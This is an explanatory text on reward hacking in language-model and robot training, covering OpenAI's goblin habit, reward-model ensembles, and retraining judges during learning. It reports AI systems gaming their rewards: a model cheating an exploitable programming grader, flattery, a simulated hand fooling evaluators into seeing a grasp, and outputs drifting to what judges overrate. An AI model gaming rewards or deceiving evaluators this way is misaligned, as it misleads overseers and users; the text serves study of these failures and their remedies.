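It is unclear whether the judge rewarded the goblins themselves or something else in the outputs that mentioned them. Those outputs may also contain more jokes and livelier comparisons, and a judge that rewarded jokes would score them higher even if goblins had no effect on the score. Replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" in the same response and scoring it again would test this, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction matters less for explaining the habit, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring output, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to repair the judge and keep using it.

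The habit was also easy to miss from outside. Arena, the site where people compare chatbots, had confirmed it in its own traffic, but simple questions could fail to provoke it. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described asking GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G and getting "giraffe" every time. The post cited such results as evidence against a cause in human-feedback training. However, the reward had made goblins more common as metaphors, which a question about animals doesn't call for.

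### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. The company tracked mentions of the two words during training, with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

This can happen because a prompt changes only the model's input, while training changes parameters that the model uses for every input. Training that makes goblin metaphors more likely in one context can therefore make them more likely in others. The same relative increase can still produce very different numbers of goblin metaphors. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.02% without it, few people using the model without the prompt will notice.

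OpenAI's figures for actual use look less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives numbers from the company's charts for the rise in mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The rate rose about fortyfold for the Nerdy personality and by less than two-thirds for the default. Perhaps the samples from training covered a different period or mixture of tasks. Whatever the reason, the chart suggests that the habit spread mostly to the other informal personalities.

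In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind of spread on two small open models. They trained copies to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a copy of Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under the others. When it was a one-line version of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Across their experiments, the further the training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the less the habit spread.

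This seems to count against OpenAI's account, since rewarding goblins under the nerdy prompt should have mostly affected responses under that prompt. But a second experiment suggests how the habit might have spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, which brought the rate under other prompts to 46%. Further training under one specific prompt raised that rate to 68%, whereas the same training without the first stage had left it at 0.4%. So once a habit is part of a model's default behaviour, rewarding it under one prompt can strengthen it under others.

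The comparison is limited because the goblin experiments trained the models on example responses, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems with an exploitable grader, the model cheated in 50% of its responses under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat.

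OpenAI describes a second way goblins could enter the default behaviour. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the responses it is shown. A reward for playfulness makes goblins more common in the outputs, some of those outputs become training examples, and the next model learns to mention goblins too. That model then mentions them more often, and the reward reinforces this further.

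This second route can work without the reward being present. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data containing creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

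PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. *The goblins are the paperclips* likewise describes the fix as asking the model nicely. Both are right about the instruction but overlook the other two steps, which address the causes OpenAI identified. OpenAI's post doesn't include measurements from a model trained entirely after those changes, so it offers no evidence that they worked.

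Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, argues that a model prevented from mentioning goblins will develop another stylistic marker. This objection applies to the word filter, which catches only words that somebody has already noticed. Removing the reward is a better fix, but a new reward for playfulness could bring the problem back with a different word. Another option is to retrain the judge to penalize the tic.

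To limit the spread, Zhao and colleagues propose adding a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses under the default prompt close to what they were before training, while leaving them free to change under the training prompt. With the "helpful assistant" prompt, this cut Qwen3-4B's goblin rate outside the training prompt from 39% to 4.5% without reducing it under the training prompt. In the programming experiment, the same idea cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the one used in training. That is useful when the behaviour is cheating, but the penalty might also suppress a nerdy personality that a designer wanted to keep.

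*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that other changes caused by a reward could be harder to detect than the goblins, which anyone can find by searching for the word. If a reward made ChatGPT slightly too confident, or changed how it framed ambiguous questions, that behaviour could spread in the same way without leaving a word to search for. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour, but the audit it describes starts from a problem that was already known.

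### The incidents compared

In the flattery case, a judge had too much weight relative to the primary signal, though it may have predicted clicks correctly. In the goblin case, the Nerdy judge had a blind spot, because it scored creature metaphors higher than they deserved. Its weight may hardly have mattered, since even a small bonus decides between two otherwise equal responses if no other judge's score depends on whether a metaphor involves a goblin.

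People also discovered the flattery faster than the goblins. The public recognised it within two days, and OpenAI, which had one new version to compare with the one before, published its detailed diagnosis a week after the release. Mentions of goblins increased over several models, and a single mention was harmless or even charming, so nobody had much reason to stop a release. OpenAI published the cause more than five months after it first measured the rise. In both cases people, including employees who used the models every day, noticed the problem before any automatic test did.

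No one has fully tested either explanation. OpenAI hasn't published the weights in either reward or said what form the judges took. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* attributes the high scores for goblins to human reviewers, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any. The Nerdy judge could equally have been a reward model or a language model with written instructions. Bogdanovici points out that OpenAI gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals and doesn't separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the reused data.

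Both cases lack the most useful evidence, a controlled rerun. For the April update, OpenAI could have trained the same model once without the click reward, and once with that reward but without the changes to memory and data. It has published no such comparison, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment in which each change may have played a part. For the goblins, the closest thing to an experiment is the sharp drop in GPT-5.4's use of the words when OpenAI retired Nerdy. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt from a model that had already finished training, so the drop confirms that the prompt brought out the habit but doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

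Outsiders have looked more closely at a different mistake, in which OpenAI accidentally let graders score models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood drew on discussions with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed with the analysis.

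## Using several reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates a certain kind of response, another trained from a different random starting point may not. This is why people use an *ensemble*, a group of models that all estimate the same thing, such as how much people would like a response. The film agent's classifier and discriminator aren't an ensemble, because they measure different things. The music accompanist's reward combined both approaches by averaging two copies of each harmony judge and then adding a discriminator.

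How to treat disagreement between scores depends on whether the judges measure the same quality. If two positivity judges give a review 0.9 and 0.2, at least one is wrong, and it is sensible to distrust the high score. If the scores come from a positivity judge and a human-likeness judge, both may be right. Rewarding the lower of two scores is a reasonable precaution in an ensemble, where the judges measure the same quality, but it ruined Qwen3-4B's mathematics when the scores were for correctness and brevity. An ensemble also can't fix a weighted sum that rewards the wrong combination of qualities.

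### The gold-model experiment

To test an ensemble, researchers have to track the true quality of a policy's outputs throughout training, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. Their experiment, run at OpenAI, works like this:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses, and the "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labels the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
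2. Smaller reward models, called proxies, train on these labels. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against one proxy.
4. The gold model scores the policy's outputs along the way, as a held-out judge.

The proxy's score keeps climbing, while the gold score climbs, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues saw this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows

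$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger $\beta$ makes the fall start earlier. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the policy has lost its entire gain once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao's team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

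Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimized further before its quality fell. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data, and that the same rise and fall in quality appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

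A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though this may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They favor this explanation because random noise in the proxy can't easily account for the fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score on average, just by less than expected.

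### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from an ensemble into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalises outputs on which the members disagree. These invented scores for the film agent show how the rules differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

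| Output | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Praise words, overrated by one member | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Brilliant but unusual review | 0.6, 1.8, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.68 |
| Template, overrated by all members | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

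The mean ranks the praise words above the good review because one member's error is large enough to outweigh the other four scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both reverse that ranking. But the minimum is too cautious and also ranks the brilliant review below the merely good one, because one member gave it a low score. The variance penalty avoids this mistake here. None of the rules addresses the template.

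Taking the minimum can also mislead because each member's zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt, so the lowest score may come from the member with the lowest zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't need this fix because only the gaps between responses matter.

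### Members that differ only in fine-tuning

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and most of their ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. The five started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in random seed, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

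In another version, the researchers made 25% of the gold model's labels wrong to imitate the noise in human choices.

With best-of-$n$ sampling of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with partly wrong labels. Using the minimum or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation with either set of labels, but using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong.

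The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on the partly wrong labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score.

The team also tracked how much the members disagreed. With wrong labels, the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward penalised variance. So the policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs that some members scored much higher than others, and the variance penalty largely prevented that.

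Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, so they seem to provide a benefit beyond that of larger reward models.

### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google were less optimistic. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which affects the starting parameters and the sample of text the model learns from. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news accurately. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

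The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had picked as the best of many. When one of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Some of the extra score was thus specific to the model's fine-tuning, and some was common to every model from the same pretraining run.

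Reward models built from the same pretraining run can share errors, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those errors. In one test, reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with the original policy's output. The chosen summary won 90.0% of the time with an ensemble of five separately pretrained models, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single model.

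The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table gives the larger model's score for the helpful assistant after training on 220-million-parameter reward models, with the mean as the combining rule:

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

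Separately pretrained members let the policy move further before its quality fell, but quality still fell.

The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less. For the largest reward models, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Using the more cautious minimum lowered the 90.0% win rate to 88.3%.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein's team then examined the outputs for habits that ensembles hadn't prevented. The assistant wrote lists in roughly half of its answers, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. The news summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating anything false. Policies trained on the ensemble's individual reward models drifted in the same directions as the policy trained on the whole ensemble.

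The list habit is odd because lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at flagging close calls but not outputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is the same kind of problem as the bent tennis rackets that most image judges failed to penalise, except that these reward models were designed to check one another.

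A short calculation shows how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each member's score has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.6. This is equivalent to splitting each error into a shared part with variance 0.6 and a private part with variance 0.4. Averaging five members divides the private variance by five and leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$. In general, for $J$ members with error variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$,

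$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding members never brings the variance below 0.6. Five members at 0.3 give a lower variance than a thousand at 0.6, which helps explain why separate pretraining helped more than extra fine-tuning runs. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and the correlation between real reward models changes as the policy changes. Eisenstein's team found that models agreed less about how to rank responses as reinforcement learning went on, even though they still shared the habits described above.

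### What disagreement can't detect

Afrin and Shihab (August 2026) build on this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They show that the error in the mean is separate from the disagreement between members. In the example above, the mean still has an error variance of 0.68, and the expected disagreement accounts for the other 0.32. A variance penalty responds only to the disagreement.

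No calculation on the scores from an ensemble of reward models can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose five models each give a response 3.0. Its true quality could be 3.0, in which case every model is correct, or 0, in which case every score is too high by 3.0. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. To do that, the designer needs outside evidence, such as a human opinion or a checkable answer, or assumptions about how the errors arise.

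Another result concerns how much searching makes things worse. If the ensemble's mean picks the best of $K$ responses, the average amount by which it overrates its choice is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.63 for one model, 2.17 for five models with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent ones. These are upper limits, and the actual overrating may be much smaller.

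The bound assumes that the errors average zero over the candidate responses and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided both assumptions still hold after each step. Reinforcement learning can easily violate them, because it moves the policy towards outputs on which all the reward models err. The result therefore applies much better to picking from a fixed generator's responses than to training a policy.

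In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, an ensemble of four, built on three different families of language model, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. So using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. However, they measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes can look like errors the four share. If all five judges had independent errors with variance 1, the errors of the four would appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Using two reference judges with independent errors would remove this bias, but Afrin and Shihab showed this only in simulation.

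Arithmetic problems gave a firmer check because their answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. Selecting by the mean of their scores gave a correct solution for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. The minimum, the variance penalty and a weighting based on the judges' correlations each reached 10.8%. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded.

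Averaged over all the judges, five did better than one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This gain is modest and comes from one task, with a generator that solved only 3% of the problems it attempted.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one to score each output. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes fairly little computation, but pretraining each model separately, which worked best for Eisenstein's team, takes far more.

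Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings, and then average each parameter across all of them. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point stay similar enough. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would produce nonsense, so the method can't combine separately pretrained reward models.

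Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each training run has probability $p$ of learning to use a given feature. Averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging parameters makes it proportional to $p^2$. The weight of a quirk that one run in five learns therefore drops from 0.2 to 0.04, while the weight of a feature that nine in ten learn drops only from 0.9 to 0.81. In tests with 25% wrong labels, the averaged model memorised fewer wrong labels than an ensemble. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, and the researchers acknowledge that if each model mostly rewards length, the average probably will too.

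In a summarising experiment by Ramé's team, a policy trained on an average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time. The language model that judged this comparison had also produced the training labels, so the comparison would not catch any mistakes those labels had passed on. The team found that averaging the models' parameters worked better than averaging their scores, but they tested score averaging with only two models because larger ensembles took too much computation. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the policy's eventual collapse but did not raise its peak performance.

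*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) tries to get variety within one model. It copies some of the model's layers into eight "experts", trains these together on preference data, and merges them back into a single set of layers. With a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, the best versions generally produced higher gold scores than four-member ensembles or WARM. Those scores still fell after peaking, but stayed well above those of an ordinary reward model.

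### Using one reward model more cautiously

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their method, SignCert-PO, gets better results than an ensemble while using only one reward model. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model would have to change to move the response's score to the other side of the group's average, which would reverse the direction of training.

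A reward model usually converts a response into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these into a score. For response $j$, let $A_j$ be the difference between its score and the group's average, $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the group's average features. The smallest change to the last layer that can flip the sign of $A_j$ has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert},$$

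and SignCert-PO multiplies $A_j$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose one response leads the average by 2 but has unusual features, at a distance of 4, so that $\Delta_j = 0.5$. Another leads by 1 at a distance of 1, so that $\Delta_j = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, their leads become 0.4 and 0.6, and the more ordinary response now gets the bigger push.

If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the multiplier is negative and training pushes the response in the opposite direction. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that this happens to a chosen share of each batch, which was 40% in one set of runs.

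These are the shares of comparisons that each policy won against reference responses, according to the gold model:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three-member ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
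| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble, which used the variance penalty, did worse than a single reward model on all four summarising tests and better on both tests of following instructions. These results are much worse than those in Coste's experiments, but the comparison put the ensemble at a disadvantage. It had three members instead of five, and each was smaller than the single reward model so that the total size would match. Four of its six results also come from a single training run. However, larger members didn't improve its result with Pythia 1B.

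SignCert-PO took about as long per training step as ordinary training and didn't need the extra memory of an ensemble. It still needed a KL penalty, and with a very weak one its gold score collapsed too. It is also unlikely to remove a shared blind spot. If a reward model gives lists a large bonus and the lists' features are fairly ordinary, $\Delta_j$ will be large and lists will keep most of their advantage.

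### The limits of a gold model

Most of these results depend on a gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that such experiments measure how far a reward model differs from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels differ from what people really want. If people pick flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices will give flattery high scores, and an ensemble that copies it perfectly will appear to have no fault.

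Coste's wrong labels don't fill this gap, because the researchers chose them at random. Random mistakes make every member less accurate, but they don't train all five to reward the same bad feature. People's mistakes often have a pattern. Ramé and colleagues note that labellers tend to rely on simple signs such as length, bullet points and politeness, and every member trained on those labels can learn to reward the same signs. This may be part of why Eisenstein's team, who used human preferences for two of their tasks, found more failures than Coste's did.

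A gold model also makes tuning unrealistically easy. Coste and colleagues picked each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, and Ono and colleagues chose their settings by gold win rate. A designer without a gold model would need new human judgements for every setting.

Finally, a gold model may share the blind spots of the models it checks. Fu and Xue trained theirs on the same preference data as their reward models. Eisenstein's main evaluator was also trained on the same data as the ensemble, so the team repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. In PaLM 2's evaluations, ensembles still helped, but the policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking.

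## Retraining the judges while the agent learns

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members learned, and the most damaging errors often concern outputs that were never in the training data. The agent produces those outputs itself, so designers can collect them, find out how good they really are and retrain the judge on the answers. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current judges for a while.
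2. Collect some of its outputs, usually high-scoring ones.
3. Label them, by asking people or using some other outside check.
4. Add the labels to the judge's training data and update the judge.
5. Go back to training the policy, and repeat.

For example, when the film agent starts writing its template, the classifier gives it 0.99 for positivity. A person who reads the template says it isn't positive, and the classifier trains on that answer. With a summed reward, the person should answer a separate question for each judge, because a single mark for overall quality wouldn't show which judge to correct.

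The designer has to decide how often to retrain the judges. Suppose an exploit starts as one output in 1,000 and its odds double with every policy update. After five updates it makes up 3% of the outputs, and after 20 it makes up 99.9%. A designer who checks every 20 updates will find the exploit, but only after it has taken over nearly all the outputs.

The choice of which outputs to label also matters. When the exploit appears in only one output in 1,000, labelling 25 outputs at random has about a 2.5% chance of catching it. Labelling the 25 highest-scoring outputs catches the exploit as soon as it appears, if the judge overrates it enough to place it among those 25.

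The other choices are who provides the labels, whether to keep the old ones, and whether the policy continues from where it stopped or restarts from an earlier version.

### Robots that fooled a success classifier

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm using only camera images. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed a finished task. With a frozen classifier, the robot failed at every task. The team's explanation is that a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier wrongly scores as successes.

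To fix this, the team paused training at fixed intervals and each time asked a person one yes-or-no question about the state the classifier had scored highest since the last question. It is more common to ask about the states where a classifier is least certain, but the team found that this worked poorly. That makes sense because an exploit is a state where the classifier is confident and wrong.

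They also tested a discriminator, which needs no questions. It trains on 80 images of success provided at the start and treats everything the robot does as failure. The team compared the methods on three tasks with a real robot:

| Task | Questions | Frozen classifier | Questions only | Discriminator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
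| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most about 0.4% of the states the robot visited, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours.

Only a "yes" from the person has an effect, because it adds the image to the examples of success. A "no" changes nothing, since the discriminator already counts that state as a failure. So the discriminator handles false successes without help, and the person's answers stop it from marking down real ones.

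Each success rate comes from ten trials, so a gap between 60% and 100% could be luck. The results may also depend on the training run. In simulation, the discriminator alone learned to push the mug with all five random seeds, but it never succeeded on the real robot. Across the simulated runs, the combination was more consistent than either part alone, which is better evidence for it than the perfect scores in the table.

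### Games and a hand that seemed to grasp

Two years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had compared a frozen reward model with an updated one. In their usual method, people compare clips of the agent's recent behaviour throughout training, and the reward model keeps learning from their choices. In one experiment, the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

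The game's own score supplied the labels in this experiment, so the labels weren't the problem. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the reward model probably learned more about losing than about winning from its clips.

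For the updated version, they asked for fewer labels as training went on, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. The stretch from one million to two million steps therefore got as many labels as the stretch from two million to four million. This schedule gave the reward model enough labels to start well and kept some for behaviour that appeared late.

They selected the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, whereas Singh's team selected by highest score. On some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random.

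People can also be wrong about what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was holding the object. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

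### A discriminator that memorised the background

A discriminator can retrain constantly without labels, but it may learn to recognise something unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned from 100 human demonstrations per task.

Early in training, the discriminator can recognise the agent by its clumsiness. As the agent's behaviour becomes more like the demonstrations, the discriminator relies more on other differences between the agent's data and the demonstrations. The agent may have no control over these differences, in which case it cannot improve its score.

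One task was to lift a red block. When the team added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. It could then use the starting positions to identify the agent's episodes, however well the robot lifted the red block.

Two checks support this explanation. The agent did much better when its training episodes started from the positions in the demonstrations. The discriminator also scored 25 newly recorded demonstrations below 0.5, as if the agent had produced them, while its scores for the original 100 approached 1. Wu and colleagues could have used this second check on the music discriminator that received the melody as input, which they suspected of memorising its training songs.

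To prevent the problem, Żołna's team used the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the person nor the robot has done anything yet. If the discriminator can tell these early frames apart, it must be using irrelevant details. Let $G(E, A)$ be the usual training objective, which is high when the discriminator $D$ separates expert frames $E$ from agent frames $A$:

$$G(E,A) = \sum_i \log D(E_i) + \log\big(1-D(A_i)\big)$$

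The new discriminator maximises

$$G(E,A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(E_{\text{early}},A_{\text{early}}).$$

The second term turns on whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance on the early frames, and trains it to unlearn whatever it used to tell those frames apart.

The table gives approximate rewards out of 200, with one point for every step on which the block is lifted. Image distortion means random changes to brightness, cropping and so on during the discriminator's training:

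| Task | Discriminator | With image distortion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Ordinary | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a block | With early-frame rule | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | Ordinary | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | With early-frame rule | 180 | 10 |

Neither remedy alone was enough with the extra blocks. The early-frame rule also works only for details that are visible before the task begins. The film agent has no obvious equivalent of a frame in which nothing has happened yet.

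### Four rounds with a language model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the loop on a 410-million-parameter language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the gold-model method, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

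Most versions improved from round to round, but by less each time, and the gains had largely levelled off after three rounds. Retraining made the biggest difference to how far the policy could safely move from its starting point. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero even further out, though every version still overoptimised to some extent.

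The team varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or the latest only | All rounds was best |
| How to use older reward models | Ignore them, combine their scores, or average their parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original model was safest |

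Using all the comparisons could help both because the reward model sees more kinds of output and because it gets four times as much data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 could matter a lot by itself. But the versions that stayed at 1,000 comparisons also improved greatly over the first round, so fresh examples helped even without more data. The team didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs, which would have shown how much the extra data contributed.

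Restarting the policy mattered because a policy that carried on from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then its outputs had become less varied, so it had fewer good alternatives to learn from. The same thing happened to the mathematics models that stopped writing long solutions. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

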